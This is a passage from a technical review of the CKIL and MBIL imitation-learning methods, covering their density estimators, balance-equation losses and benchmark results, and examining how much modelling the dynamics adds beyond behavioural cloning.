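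In standard kernel theory, the typical error of a density estimate over d numbers shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(4+d)), where n is the number of samples, if the density has two smooth derivatives and the bandwidth is well chosen. Halving the error therefore takes 2^((4+d)/2) times as much data, or about six times as much for a single number. In CartPole the state has four numbers, so a state and its successor together have eight, and the factor is 64. In HalfCheetah a tuple also includes six continuous motor commands, which brings it to 46 numbers and the factor to about 34 million.

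These figures assume that the data could lie anywhere in the space. A running robot repeats a similar gait, so its tuples occupy a small part of the 46-dimensional space, and a good estimator might need far less data. Still, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that CKIL has difficulty with high-dimensional problems. Each of MBIL's tests on simulated robots used one expert trajectory of at most 1,000 steps, which provided at most 999 tuples for estimating P̂ and T̂.

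### Normalizing flows

MBIL replaces the kernel formula with conditional normalizing flows, which are neural networks that represent probability densities. A flow transforms complicated data into a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, by a function that can be reversed. If z = g(x,c) is the transformed value of x given the condition c, then

p(x|c) = p_Z(g(x,c)) × |det(dg/dx)|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density. The determinant measures how much g stretches or compresses space around x, and multiplying by it keeps the total probability at 1. Suppose the robot's next position has a mean of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The function z = (x − 2.0)/0.1 turns it into a standard Gaussian. At x = 2.1, z is 1, where the Gaussian density is 0.242. The function stretches distances by a factor of 10, so the density of the next position there is 2.42 per metre.

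Agrawal and colleagues train separate flows to estimate T and P. For T, x is the next state s' and c is the pair (s,a). For P, x is the next pair (s',a') and c is again (s,a).

One simple function can describe only simple densities, so a flow applies several in a row, and the logarithms of their determinants add up. For a general function of 17 variables, computing the determinant is slow and reversing the function may be impossible. Coupling blocks avoid both problems. A block splits its input into two parts, u and v, leaves u alone and changes v by

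v_new = v × exp(r(u,c)) + t(u,c).

Here r and t are the outputs of a neural network. The block is easy to reverse because it leaves u unchanged, so one can compute r and t again, subtract t and divide by exp(r). The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the entries of r. The network never has to be reversed, so it can be as complicated as necessary. Later blocks change the part that earlier blocks leave unchanged.

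MBIL uses the RealNVP design, with coupling blocks from a public software library. One network processes the pair (s,a), and another network in each block adapts the result for that block.

Training adjusts the networks to maximise the total log-probability of the observed successors, which is the sum of log p(x|c) over the recorded tuples. Once both flows are trained, evaluating P̂ or T̂ takes one pass through a network instead of a comparison with every tuple.

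Agrawal and colleagues chose flows because they can represent densities with several peaks, give exact likelihoods and don't need a carefully chosen bandwidth, as kernels do. They also cite a proof that flows with this type of coupling can approximate any distribution under suitable conditions, but the proof does not guarantee that training on 999 tuples will find the right density.

Agrawal goes further and writes that MBIL overcomes the curse of dimensionality that affects kernels. The theory does not yet support so strong a claim, as the MBIL paper leaves both asymptotic and finite-sample bounds to future work. *CINDES* (Dai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural density estimators have outperformed classical ones on real data, but that it is unclear whether they learn faster when the density has a simple low-dimensional structure. It proposes a new estimator to address this. MBIL's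 test scores are only indirect evidence about its density estimates, because its loss also includes a cloning term that does not use them.

### Deterministic simulators and added noise

In many standard test environments, such as CartPole and HalfCheetah, a given state and action always lead to the same next state. T(s'|s,a) then puts all its probability on a single point, so it has no density, and the smoothness assumption in the consistency theorem fails.

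Maximum likelihood fails in this case. Suppose a flow predicts the next position exactly and centers a Gaussian on it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at the recorded position is about 4. With 0.001 it is about 400, and it grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks. Training therefore keeps narrowing the density until something other than the likelihood stops it. Discrete commands cause the same problem in P̂, since a flow can keep concentrating density on the few values that occur.

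Very narrow densities also make the policy hard to recover. For a 17-dimensional state, a standard deviation of 0.001 in each dimension makes log T̂ about 102 at the predicted point, while the log of an action probability is usually only a few units. A 1 percent error in log T̂ would change the inferred probability by a factor of about 2.8.

MBIL adds Gaussian noise when it trains both flows. Agrawal and colleagues describe the noise as a regulariser that makes training more stable when data are scarce. In a deterministic simulator, the noise also gives the next state a proper density whose width cannot fall below that of the noise, so the likelihood has a maximum.

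Adding noise to the training data brings back the choice of bandwidth, which flows were supposed to remove. Suppose the programmer adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation h to every entry of a tuple each time it is used. The flow then trains on samples from a mixture of Gaussians centred on the records, and the density that best fits them is exactly the kernel estimate with bandwidth h. Because a flow has limited capacity and training time, it may smooth between records more sensibly than the kernel estimate, but the size of the noise still determines how much detail survives. For example, if the expert switches from right to left exactly at 2.0 m, noise of 0.1 m makes the switch gradual in the estimate.

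The group's later method for changing dynamics instead reweights recorded transitions (s,a,s') directly. Agrawal and colleagues chose this approach partly to avoid handling T explicitly.

### Choosing the bandwidths without interaction

In the CKIL experiments, Agrawal and colleagues tuned the three bandwidths according to "what yielded better performance". The paper measures performance by the trained policy's average reward in the simulator. If they used the same measure for tuning, they had to run candidate policies in the environment and observe rewards, and the strictly batch setting allows neither.

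The comparison with other algorithms still has some value, since the authors also tuned the learning rates of the competing methods individually. But CKIL's scores may be better than a user with only a fixed log could expect. Tuning three extra settings to the test environment could matter most when there are few trajectories, because the estimate then depends more on the bandwidth.

Bandwidths can be chosen from the log alone. The CKIL paper suggests systematic methods for problems where manual tuning is impractical. The usual method is cross-validation, which sets some records aside, estimates the density from the rest, and keeps the bandwidth that best fits the records set aside. Peter Hall, Jeffrey Racine and Qi Li developed a version for conditional densities in 2004, which *A Doeblin-Anchored Contrastive Chart for Learning Markov Transition Kernels* (2026) cites as earlier work on the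 problem. Their version can also give an irrelevant variable a bandwidth so wide that the variable drops out of the estimate, which helps in high dimensions.

Cross-validation is more reliable when it holds out whole trajectories rather than single tuples. If only one tuple is held out, the tuples just before and after it remain in the data and are nearly identical to it, so a very narrow bandwidth looks accurate because the estimate only interpolates between neighbouring moments. With a single trajectory, the best available substitute is to hold out a long stretch of it, but this leaves even less data for the estimate and may remove the only visit to some part of the state space.

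## Turning the balance equation into a training loss

Once P̂ and T̂ are fixed, the policy is the only unknown in the balance equation. Agrawal describes imitation as finding the policy that best satisfies the equation, but which policy is best depends on how the loss measures the misfit. CKIL uses the difference between the two sides. MBIL uses the difference between their logarithms and adds a cloning loss. The choice of measure affects which of the expert's recorded actions count most.

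### The CKIL algorithm

CKIL represents the policy as a neural network that takes a state and returns a probability for each action. In the CKIL paper, Agrawal and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Give the policy network initial weights.
2. Cut the expert trajectories into tuples (s,a,s',a') and put them in a buffer.
3. Build the kernel estimates P̂ and T̂ from the buffer.
4. Draw a batch of tuples at random.
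5. Compute the loss on the batch.
6. Adjust the policy's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and go back to step 4.

The loss is

sum over (s',a') and (s,a) of [P̂(s',a'|s,a) − pi(a'|s') T̂(s'|s,a)]² − lambda × sum over s' of H(pi(·|s')).

The first part measures how far the policy is from satisfying the balance equation. Suppose that on the three-cell track the estimates are exact and the policy commands right at the dock with probability 0.7. For the move from (2, right) to (3, right), P̂ is 0.72 and the product of policy and dynamics is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the squared difference is about 0.026. This difference falls to zero when the policy's probability of commanding right reaches the expert's, 0.9.

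The two sums run separately, so the loss combines every starting pair in the batch with every successor, even if they never occur together in the log. A batch of 100 tuples gives 10,000 combinations. Most have almost no effect, because if (s,a) is very unlikely to lead to s', both P̂ and T̂ are close to zero and any policy fits. The extra combinations are informative when (s,a) often leads to s' but the expert then took a different action from the one in the combination. For example, if the expert always chose "right" when (s,a) led to s', P̂ for "left" is zero, and the loss penalises any probability the policy gives to "left".

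### The entropy bonus

The second part of the loss rewards randomness. H is the entropy of the policy in state s',

H(pi(·|s')) = −sum over a' of pi(a'|s') log pi(a'|s').

With two actions, H is zero if the policy always chooses the same one, 0.33 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0.69, its maximum, if it chooses both equally often. Lambda sets the weight of this bonus. Agrawal and colleagues add it because small errors in P̂ and T̂ can cause large errors in the inferred policy. The bonus discourages the policy from making extreme choices based on noisy estimates, but it also pulls the policy away from the expert's when the estimates are right.

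The size of this pull depends on T̂. Suppose a state has one predecessor, the estimates imply that the expert chooses right with probability 0.9, and lambda is 0.1. If T̂ for the transition is 0.8, minimising the loss gives a probability of about 0.84. If T̂ is 0.08, the squared error for the same policy is 100 times smaller, and the bonus pulls the probability down to about 0.52, so the learner would act almost at random despite the expert's clear preference.

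In continuous problems, the effect of lambda also depends on the units. A density per centimetre is 100 times smaller than the same density per metre, so switching a position from metres to centimetres shrinks the squared error by a factor of 10,000 but leaves the entropy unchanged. A lambda that works in one set of units may therefore be far too large in another.

### Which expert actions CKIL counts most

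When P̂ and T̂ are relative frequencies and lambda is zero, the difference inside the square equals T̂ × (P̂/T̂ − pi). Each predecessor (s,a) of s' therefore gives its own estimate of the policy, P̂/T̂, and the loss weights the squared error of that estimate by T̂². This result follows from the loss Agrawal and colleagues use, though they do not claim it.

The CKIL paper leaves open how much each pair counts but suggests using its frequency in the dataset. Random batches have much the same effect, since common pairs appear in them more often. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

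pi(a'|s') = [sum over (s,a) of N(s,a,s',a') T̂(s'|s,a)] / [sum over (s,a) of N(s,a,s') T̂(s'|s,a)].

This is an average of what the expert did in s', with each observation weighted by the estimated probability of the transition that led there. Behavioural cloning uses the same formula without the T̂ terms, so it weights all observations equally.

Suppose the expert reaches s' from two state-action pairs, x and y:

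| Pair | Visits | Arrivals in s' | "Left" after arriving | T̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1.0 |
| y | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |

The data contain 12 commands to go left in 20 arrivals, so cloning gives left a probability of 0.60. The balance loss counts each arrival from y as half an observation, which gives (8 + 2)/(10 + 5), or 0.67. If the loss weighted x and y equally instead of by their number of visits, the probability would be 0.72.

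If the expert's choice depends only on the current state, the arrivals from x deserve no extra weight. All 20 commands are samples from the same policy, and the difference between 8 and 4 is due to chance. Both averages approach the right answer as the data grow, but the weighted one is less precise. Here the difference in precision is small, because the weighted average is about as precise as an equal average of 18 observations. But if 10 arrivals came from a pair that always leads to s' and 100 came from pairs that lead there 5 percent of the time, the weighted average would be only as precise as an equal average of 22 observations, although the log contains 110.

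If every pair in the log occurs only once, every T̂ in the formula is 1, so the balance loss gives the same policy as cloning. In continuous problems, pairs almost never repeat, so any difference from cloning must come from how the kernels pool nearby records.

With counts, the ratios P̂/T̂ for the different actions add up to 1, but with kernels they may not. CKIL's network ends in a softmax layer, which makes its outputs add up to 1, so the policy can't match ratios that don't. Suppose the expert goes left 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent, but both ratios are 1.4 times too high. If the loss weights the two actions by how often they occur, the best valid policy goes left with probability 0.68. If both ratios are half what they should be, it goes left with probability 0.50. Overestimating P̂ therefore makes the learner's choices less random than the expert's, and underestimating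 it makes them more random.

Such errors of scale can be large when actions are discrete. If a programmer codes left and right as 0 and 1 and smooths them with a Gaussian of bandwidth 0.1, the kernel's density at a recorded action is about 4. Unless the programmer corrects for this, P̂ is about four times too high, and without an entropy bonus the policy in this example would always go left. Tuning the bandwidths and lambda together could hide the problem.

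### The MBIL algorithm

MBIL keeps the general procedure but changes the density estimates and the loss. In the MBIL paper, Agrawal and colleagues give these steps:

1. Initialise three networks: the policy and the normalizing flows for P and T.
2. Fill a buffer with tuples, as in CKIL.
3. Train the two flows to maximise the log-probability of the recorded successors.
4. Draw a batch of tuples and evaluate log P̂ and log T̂ on each one.
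5. Compute the loss, adjust only the policy's weights, and go back to step 4.

The loss is

alpha × sum over tuples of [log P̂(s',a'|s,a) − log pi(a'|s') − log T̂(s'|s,a)]² + beta × sum over tuples of L(s,a).

The first term, the dynamics loss, is zero when the balance equation holds for every tuple in the batch. It uses only logged tuples, so a batch of 100 needs 100 comparisons instead of 10,000. It compares logarithms, so it measures relative rather than absolute errors. A change of units multiplies P̂ and T̂ by the same factor, which cancels, so the loss avoids CKIL's problem with metres and centimetres.

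Relative errors can be large for rare actions. If the policy commands right at the dock with probability 0.7 instead of the expert's 0.9, its probability is too low by a factor of about 1.3 for right and too high by a factor of 3 for left. The squared log errors are about 0.06 for right and 1.2 for left. The expert commands left only a tenth of the time at the dock, but those tuples make up about two thirds of the expected loss there.

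The second term, L, is a behavioural cloning loss. For tasks with discrete actions, such as CartPole, Agrawal and colleagues use the usual −log pi(a|s). For the simulated robots, they use the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's motor commands, because earlier research had found that this form of cloning works well there.

The robots' policy is a Gaussian distribution over commands, and the network outputs its mean and standard deviation. If the cloning loss compares the expert's command with the mean, it does not constrain the standard deviation, so only the dynamics loss determines how random the policy is.

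The two terms also cover slightly different parts of a trajectory, but together they cover every recorded action. The dynamics loss trains the policy on the second pair of each tuple, so it never uses the expert's first action. The cloning loss, as the pseudocode defines it, uses the first pair of each tuple and leaves out the last action.

### Why MBIL includes a cloning loss

Agrawal and colleagues describe the cloning loss as regularising the balance loss "around a behavioral cloning policy". The cloning loss replaces CKIL's entropy bonus, so where the density estimates are poor, the learner defaults to the expert's recorded actions instead of random ones.

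They compare this combination to the training of large language models, where developers first train a model on example answers and then improve it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. But human feedback adds information that the example answers don't contain, whereas both of MBIL's terms use the same expert log.

Let d = log P̂ − log T̂ − log pi be the difference that the dynamics term squares. The negative gradient of this term with respect to log pi(a'|s') is 2 × alpha × d, while that of the log-likelihood cloning term with respect to the log-probability of each recorded action is the constant beta. The dynamics term therefore acts like cloning with a different weight for each tuple. The weight shrinks as the policy approaches its target and becomes negative once the policy passes it.

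Suppose the log contains only one action in some state, and P̂/T̂ for it is 0.9. Cloning alone would push a flexible policy towards certainty, but the dynamics loss pulls the action's probability back whenever it exceeds 0.9. This could limit overfitting if 0.9 is a good estimate. However, MBIL evaluates the flows on the same tuples they were trained on, so they may already overestimate the probability of the recorded actions.

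How much each term matters depends on d as well as on alpha and beta. In the best of four settings on the simulated robot Walker2d, alpha was 0.001 and beta was 1, but the dynamics loss can still matter with such a small weight. For example, if a robot has one motor and its policy has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two terms push the policy's mean equally hard towards the expert's command when d is 10. A value that large is plausible early in training, because d is a difference between log-densities over many dimensions. As the policy gets closer to its target, d shrinks and cloning becomes more important.

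### How the dynamics cancel out

The balance loss appears to teach the policy about the environment, since it contains a model of the dynamics. A short derivation, which is not in the MBIL paper, shows that most of this information cancels. The flow for P describes the next state and the next action together, so the chain rule splits it into two factors:

P̂(s',a'|s,a) = P̂(s'|s,a) × P̂(a'|s',s,a).

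The first factor is the flow's own model of the dynamics. The second is its model of what the expert does in s', given the previous state and action. Subtracting log T̂ gives the target for log pi(a'|s'):

log P̂(a'|s',s,a) + [log P̂(s'|s,a) − log T̂(s'|s,a)].

If the two flows assign the same probability to the next state, the bracket is zero and MBIL fits the policy to an estimate of the expert's action density. This estimate is a kind of cloned policy, learned from the same log with the previous state and action as extra inputs. Those inputs are irrelevant if the expert has no memory, but a flow trained on 999 tuples may still fit accidental patterns in them.

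If the flows disagree, the bracket adds an error to the target. Suppose both predict HalfCheetah's next state correctly, but the flow for T has a standard deviation of 0.10 in each of the 17 dimensions and the flow for P has 0.11. At the predicted state, the density from P is lower by a factor of 1.1^17, or about 5, so the target for the action density is about five times too low. The policy can match this target by increasing the standard deviation of each of its six motor commands by about 31 percent, which makes the robot's movements needlessly imprecise.

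In a noisy environment, such errors partly average out, because the wider density is too low near the centre and too high further away, and recorded states fall in both regions. But HalfCheetah is deterministic, so if the flows predict well, every recorded state lies near the centre. The errors then have the same sign on almost every tuple, and more data from the same simulator would not remove them.

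With discrete actions, the target may be impossible to reach. If the flow treats the commands 0 and 1 as numbers with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, its density at a command that the expert chooses 90 percent of the time is about 3.6. A probability can't exceed 1, so unless the programmer converts the density into a probability, d stays positive and the dynamics loss pushes the policy towards certainty, as cloning does.

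The x and y example shows that the two balance losses can differ even when the dynamics are the same for both. If relative frequencies replace the flows and beta is zero, MBIL's targets for left are 0.8 on the eight tuples from x and 0.4 on the four from y, with a geometric mean of 0.63. The geometric mean for right is 0.46. These add up to more than 1, and the valid policy with the lowest dynamics loss goes left with probability 0.58. From the same 20 observations, cloning gives 0.60 and CKIL's loss gives 0.67. All three methods have the same information about the expert, so the differences come from how each loss averages the data.

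### Where the losses evaluate the learner

In both losses, the product pi(a'|s') T̂(s'|s,a) is the estimated probability that the learner moves from (s,a) to (s',a'). Each loss therefore compares the learner's chain with the expert's, but only one step at a time and only from state-action pairs in the expert's data. Neither algorithm generates trajectories by repeatedly sampling actions from pi and next states from T̂.

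As a result, the learner's mistakes do not affect where the loss evaluates it, which is the same covariate shift problem that affects cloning. Suppose a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the edge of the road at every step. After 50 steps the car may be somewhere the expert never drove, but the loss only includes 50 small errors near the middle of the road.

For recordings without actions, *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) instead minimises a distance between the expert's whole chain and the chain that the learner's policy induces, and estimates the gradient from the learner's own behaviour. CKIL and MBIL could in principle use T̂ to simulate the learner, but the simulation would become unreliable once the learner left the region covered by the expert's data.

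### Transitions into a terminal state

A terminal state has no next action, so the final transition of an episode cannot form a complete tuple. Both algorithms take a list of state-action pairs as input, so the terminal state is missing and the final transition is lost unless the programmer adds something to the log. The last action still appears as the a' of the previous tuple, but no tuple includes its outcome.

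Leaving out the final transition does not bias the policy as long as both density estimates omit it. Suppose the expert takes action a in state s ten times, falls four times and reaches s' six times, where it always chooses right. If both estimates use only the six complete tuples, P̂ and T̂ are both 1, and their ratio correctly gives a probability of 1 for right. If T̂ also includes the falls, it drops to 0.6 and the ratio rises to 1.67. Omitting the falls from both estimates therefore gives the correct policy, but T̂ then assigns zero probability to falling, even though the expert fell in four of the ten attempts.

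Other imitation methods usually extend the trajectory instead. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) introduces an artificial absorbing state, which the agent never leaves once it enters. An extra input is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere. *SQIL* (2019) describes the same method as adding a transition to the absorbing state at the end of each recording, followed by a transition from that state to itself.

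With a placeholder action in the absorbing state, the final transition would fit the balance equation but teach the policy almost nothing. The equation constrains the action in s', and the absorbing state offers no choice of action. The equation does not evaluate the earlier action that caused the fall. The MBIL paper's claim that final transitions must also obey the equation therefore matters less.

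Agrawal and colleagues use that claim to explain why MBIL avoids a bias that affects reward-based methods. These methods learn the value of each state, and some assume that terminal states have a value of zero. If the learned reward is always positive, any ending looks bad, even a successful landing. If it is always negative, the learner may prefer to end the episode as soon as possible. *LS-IQ* (2023) corrects this by giving the absorbing state the value of receiving its reward forever, r/(1 − gamma). With a reward of 1 per step and gamma at 0.99, that value is 100.

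The size of the bias varies between methods. *SQIL* implicitly gives terminal states in demonstrations a reward of zero, and it worked both in tasks where the agent should avoid ending the episode and in tasks where success requires ending it. MBIL and behavioural cloning avoid the bias because they don't use rewards or state values.

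## Results on control benchmarks

Agrawal and colleagues tested CKIL and MBIL in simulators, scoring each trained policy by its total reward. They report that every method they compared does about as well as the expert when demonstrations are plentiful, so they focus on small datasets. Both papers show the scores in plots, not tables, and describe them in words such as "near-expert", which makes it hard to give exact margins.

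### CKIL on classic control tasks

In the 2023 CKIL preprint, Agrawal and colleagues used four tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated environments. Two of them, MountainCar and CartPole, appeared earlier. The other two are Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a given height, and LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must use its engines to land safely. The expert for MountainCar was a policy from a textbook, and the experts for the other tasks were trained agents from a public library.

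The discrete version ran on MountainCar, using the 15 by 15 grid and estimates from counts. The learner's score improved with more trajectories, from 1 to 50, and reached expert level at 50. The plot shows only CKIL, so it is unclear whether cloning would have needed more or fewer. MountainCar has the simplest state of the four tasks but needed by far the most demonstrations, possibly because counts from one grid cell provide no information about the cell next to it, whereas kernels pool nearby records.

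The other three tasks kept their continuous states. Agrawal and colleagues drew 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories at random from a pool of 1,000, trained each algorithm until it converged, and averaged the policy's total reward over 300 test episodes. They did this 10 times with new trajectories and new initial weights. The procedure follows Jarrett and colleagues, whose own algorithm, EDM, was one of six baselines:

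- Behavioural cloning.
- EDM, which trains a policy together with a model of the states the expert visits.
- RCAL, which treats imitation as classification and favours policies whose implied rewards are mostly zero.
- AVRIL, which estimates a policy and a probability distribution over possible rewards at the same time.
- DSFN, an offline version of inverse reinforcement learning that uses neural networks to predict which features of the environment a policy will encounter.
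- ValueDICE, a distribution matching method that can run on a fixed dataset.

All six baselines used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. CKIL reached expert level in Acrobot with a single trajectory. In CartPole it came close with one trajectory and reached expert level with three. In LunarLander it nearly matched the expert with three trajectories, and Agrawal and colleagues call its lead over all six baselines there considerable.

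The Acrobot result is surprising given how little data it used. A good policy finishes the task in roughly 100 steps, so one trajectory provides about 100 tuples. The state has six numbers, so T̂ has to relate 12 numbers and a command. By the standard theory of kernel estimates, 100 tuples are far too few for an accurate estimate unless the data occupy a small part of the space. CKIL's score therefore suggests that a policy can do well in Acrobot even with rough density estimates, and it is not good evidence that the estimates were accurate.

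CKIL's entropy bonus and tuned bandwidths also gave it advantages over the cloning baseline that have nothing to do with the dynamics. A cloning baseline with the same entropy bonus and equally careful tuning would have been more informative.

### MBIL on the same tasks

Agrawal and colleagues evaluated MBIL with the same procedure on Acrobot, CartPole and LunarLander. They kept the six baselines and added IQ-Learn, which learns a single function that determines both a reward and a policy. MBIL generally scored highest, followed by IQ-Learn. The table shows how many trajectories each balance method needed, according to the written results.

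| Task | CKIL | MBIL |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (grid) | Expert level with 50 | Not tested |
| Acrobot | Expert level with 1 | Near-expert with at most 3 |
| CartPole | Close to expert with 1, expert level with 3 | Near-expert with 1 |
| LunarLander | Nearly expert with 3 | Near-expert with at most 3 |

These results provide no evidence that MBIL needs less data than CKIL on small problems. Agrawal and colleagues justify switching to normalizing flows by stating that they outperform kernel density estimates, but they did not include CKIL as a baseline. Even a direct comparison would not have isolated the effect of the density estimator, because MBIL also uses a different loss and adds a cloning term.

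### Simulated robots with one trajectory

The harder tests used four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is a standard benchmark for continuous control: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. Hopper has three motors and a state of 11 numbers, while Walker2d and HalfCheetah each have six motors and a state of 17 numbers.

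Each learner received one expert trajectory from a dataset released with ValueDICE. Agrawal and colleagues tested the policy over 10 episodes after every 500 training updates and averaged the results over five random seeds. They compared MBIL with cloning, ValueDICE and two later methods from the same family, SoftDICE and ODICE.

Most of the omissions from this list are reasonable. EDM and AVRIL cannot handle continuous actions, and several other methods need extra data or access to the environment. Agrawal and colleagues left out IQ-Learn, the strongest baseline on the classic tasks, because earlier research had found that its value estimates grow without limit on these robots in the strictly batch setting. They did not report a run of their own to confirm this.

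MBIL came close to the expert's score on all four robots. Cloning and SoftDICE were the strongest baselines, although SoftDICE had trouble with Walker2d. ValueDICE's performance declined, and ODICE also did poorly. Agrawal and colleagues attribute these failures to biased gradients and to wrong assumptions about terminal states.

Cloning did well at first on Ant and Walker2d, but its score fell as training continued, even with a regulariser meant to prevent this. MBIL's score did not fall in this way, which is a practical advantage in the strictly batch setting, where a user cannot run the policy to find out when to stop training. The written results do not show whether MBIL also learned a better policy than cloning did at its best. If the difference was small, cloning with a reliable stopping rule based on the log alone might do about as well.

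### The Walker2d ablation

To find out which part of the loss was responsible, Agrawal and colleagues trained MBIL on Walker2d with four combinations of weights, again from one trajectory:

| Weight on dynamics loss (alpha) | Weight on cloning loss (beta) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Below near-expert level |
| 1 | 0 | Similar to cloning alone, slightly better late in training |
| 1 | 0.001 | Below near-expert level |
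| 0.001 | 1 | Near-expert |

The balance equation alone therefore performed little better than cloning alone. This would be expected if most of the information about the dynamics cancels, as the derivation in the previous section suggests.

It is harder to explain why cloning improved so much when the dynamics loss had a weight of only 0.001. The transition model may contribute something that cloning lacks, but a small amount of some other loss might also have kept the policy from overfitting a single trajectory. A control experiment could keep the squared-error cloning term and replace the dynamics loss with a small amount of log-likelihood cloning. If that also reached near-expert scores, the transition model would be unnecessary.

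The ablation covers only one robot, on which cloning deteriorates during training. Agrawal and colleagues do not report a similar decline on Hopper or HalfCheetah, so the dynamics loss may help less there. The ratio of alpha to beta also goes from 1,000 to 0.001 with nothing in between, so the results don't show how precisely a user would have to choose the weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared the settings by their reward in the simulator, which a user with only a log could not do.

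### Noise and density models in the baselines

MBIL differs from its baselines in more than the balance equation. Agrawal and colleagues describe adding Gaussian noise only for MBIL's density models. The noise does not alter the states the policy network receives, but it smooths the targets the network learns from. Smoother targets could help with one trajectory whether or not the method uses the dynamics. In their 2026 paper on changing dynamics, Agrawal and colleagues list noise injection among the known ways to make imitation more stable, although the method they cite adds noise to the expert's actions during recording.

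None of the baselines used normalizing flows. MBIL's Gaussian robot policy learns partly from targets produced by a much more flexible density model. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control* (2025) proposes flows for control in general, including cloning by maximum likelihood. A cloned flow policy would have a density model as flexible as MBIL's but no transition law. Freund, Sarafian and Kraus had already used flows to model the distribution of states that a policy visits, in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023).

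One could separate these explanations by replacing the target in MBIL's dynamics loss, log P̂ − log T̂, with the output of a single flow that predicts the expert's action from the current state. With the same training noise, cloning term and weights, the modified method would lack only MBIL's transition model. If it scored as well as MBIL, the gain would come from the flow, the noise or the combination of two losses. A clearly worse score would be the first direct evidence that modelling the dynamics helps.

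### What the scores measure

All the plots show reward, which is an indirect measure of imitation. CartPole gives one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. A policy that makes small, rapid corrections and one that lets the pole sway slowly can both score 500, although they induce different chains. A perfect score therefore shows that the learner can do the task, but not that it has reproduced the expert's chain. Reward can also exaggerate differences between policies. In Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so a policy that differs from the expert's in only a few states may lose most of its score.

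Imitation can be measured more directly. *A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions* (2025) reports both the learner's reward and how far its trajectory departs from the expert's. One could also compute the balance error on expert trajectories that the learner has not seen. Agrawal and colleagues had ample data for this, with a pool of 1,000 trajectories for each classic task.

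On the classic tasks, 300 episodes are enough to measure each policy precisely, but there are only 10 policies for each dataset size. Each robot has only five runs, so the standard error of an average score is 45 percent of the standard deviation between runs. The 10 runs on the classic tasks used different expert trajectories, but for the robots, Agrawal and colleagues mention only different random seeds. If all five runs used the same trajectory, the error bars leave out the effect of how informative that demonstration is, which could be large when there is only one.

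The balance approach should help most when the same action can have different results, but most of these simulators are deterministic once the episode has started. The experiments also use clean, low-dimensional states, so they provide little evidence of how the approach would perform on camera images, or on the hospital records and road traffic that motivate the strictly batch setting.

Agrawal and colleagues end the MBIL paper by citing further results in an appendix and concluding that MBIL handles distribution shift better than other strictly batch algorithms. This result would bear directly on covariate shift, but the main text gives neither the design of the test nor its scores. A convincing test would start each learner in states that the expert rarely visited and measure how often it recovers.

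### Use by other researchers

No other group appears to have published a replication of CKIL or MBIL. Agrawal wrote in 2026 that MBIL achieves state-of-the-art performance on MuJoCo from a single trajectory, but the evidence comes from the group's own experiments, in which it also ran the baselines.

Some later papers on the same robots do not compare their methods with either algorithm. A comparison would have been natural in *A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions*, which also uses the dynamics to try to improve on cloning and includes Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah in its tests. Its baselines are cloning and a method that trains on simulated rollouts. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the same four robots as MBIL and names 14 baselines, none of them a balance method. This omission matters less, because many of the 14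 learn by interacting with the environment, which MBIL is designed to avoid.

In the group's follow-up on changing dynamics, Agrawal and colleagues also leave out CKIL and MBIL and compare the new method only with cloning and a robust version of cloning. They write that balance methods fail when the dynamics change, because these methods assume the same dynamics in training and in use. That is a plausible inference from how the methods work, but the paper does not test it, even though its experiments use the same four robots and MBIL would have been an obvious baseline.

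## What the balance loss can add to behavioural cloning

MBIL scored higher than behavioural cloning in the paper's experiments, but these did not isolate the effect of the transition model. Theoretical work on learning from expert recordings alone gives another way to judge how much that model could contribute.

Cloning treats each recorded state-action pair as a separate example and ignores the order of the pairs. In the MBIL paper, Agrawal and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because the balance equation is the only mathematical structure that ties a trajectory together, and that a learner that ignores it will probably do worse than it could. They also link this omission to cloning's problems with covariate shift. Jarrett and colleagues had similarly argued in 2020 that cloning fails to use the information in the distribution of states the expert visits.

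### Why maximum likelihood leads back to cloning

The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy terms and transition terms, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(trajectory) = log P(s0) + sum over t of log pi(a_t|s_t) + sum over t of log T(s_(t+1)|s_t,a_t).

A statistician modelling the whole Markov process would choose the policy and the transition law that maximise this sum over all the recordings. The policy appears only in the middle term, and maximising that term is behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) start from this equivalence in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, noting that cloning with the loss −log pi(a|s) is maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over whole trajectories.

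Suppose a recording from the three-cell track shows the robot going right in cell 1, in cell 2 and at the dock. A policy that commands right with probability 0.9 gives these commands a probability of 0.9³, or 0.73, and a policy that does so with probability 0.7 gives them 0.34. The recording is therefore about twice as likely under the first policy. Each probability must also be multiplied by the chance that the wheels gripped twice, but that factor is the same for both policies, so learning whether the wheels grip 80 or 50 percent of the time would not change the comparison.

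For the same reason, shuffling the pairs loses no evidence about the policy. If the expert's choice depends only on the current state, the log's only evidence about the policy is the number of times the expert took each action in each state.

This argument assumes that the log includes the expert's actions. Without them, the learner has to sum over the possible actions at each step, and the policy and dynamics no longer separate. The argument also assumes that nothing known in advance links the policy to the dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a link, because an expert pursuing a goal chooses actions for their effects. The balance equation provides no link because it holds for any policy that depends only on the current state.

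High likelihood also doesn't guarantee good performance. The same driving mistake does more harm at the edge of a cliff than in an open field, and the difference comes from the dynamics. A loss could use a transition model to give more weight to harmful mistakes. CKIL's loss does reweight the expert's actions, but according to how probable the transition into each state was, not how much harm a mistake there would do.

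### Regularisation with few recordings

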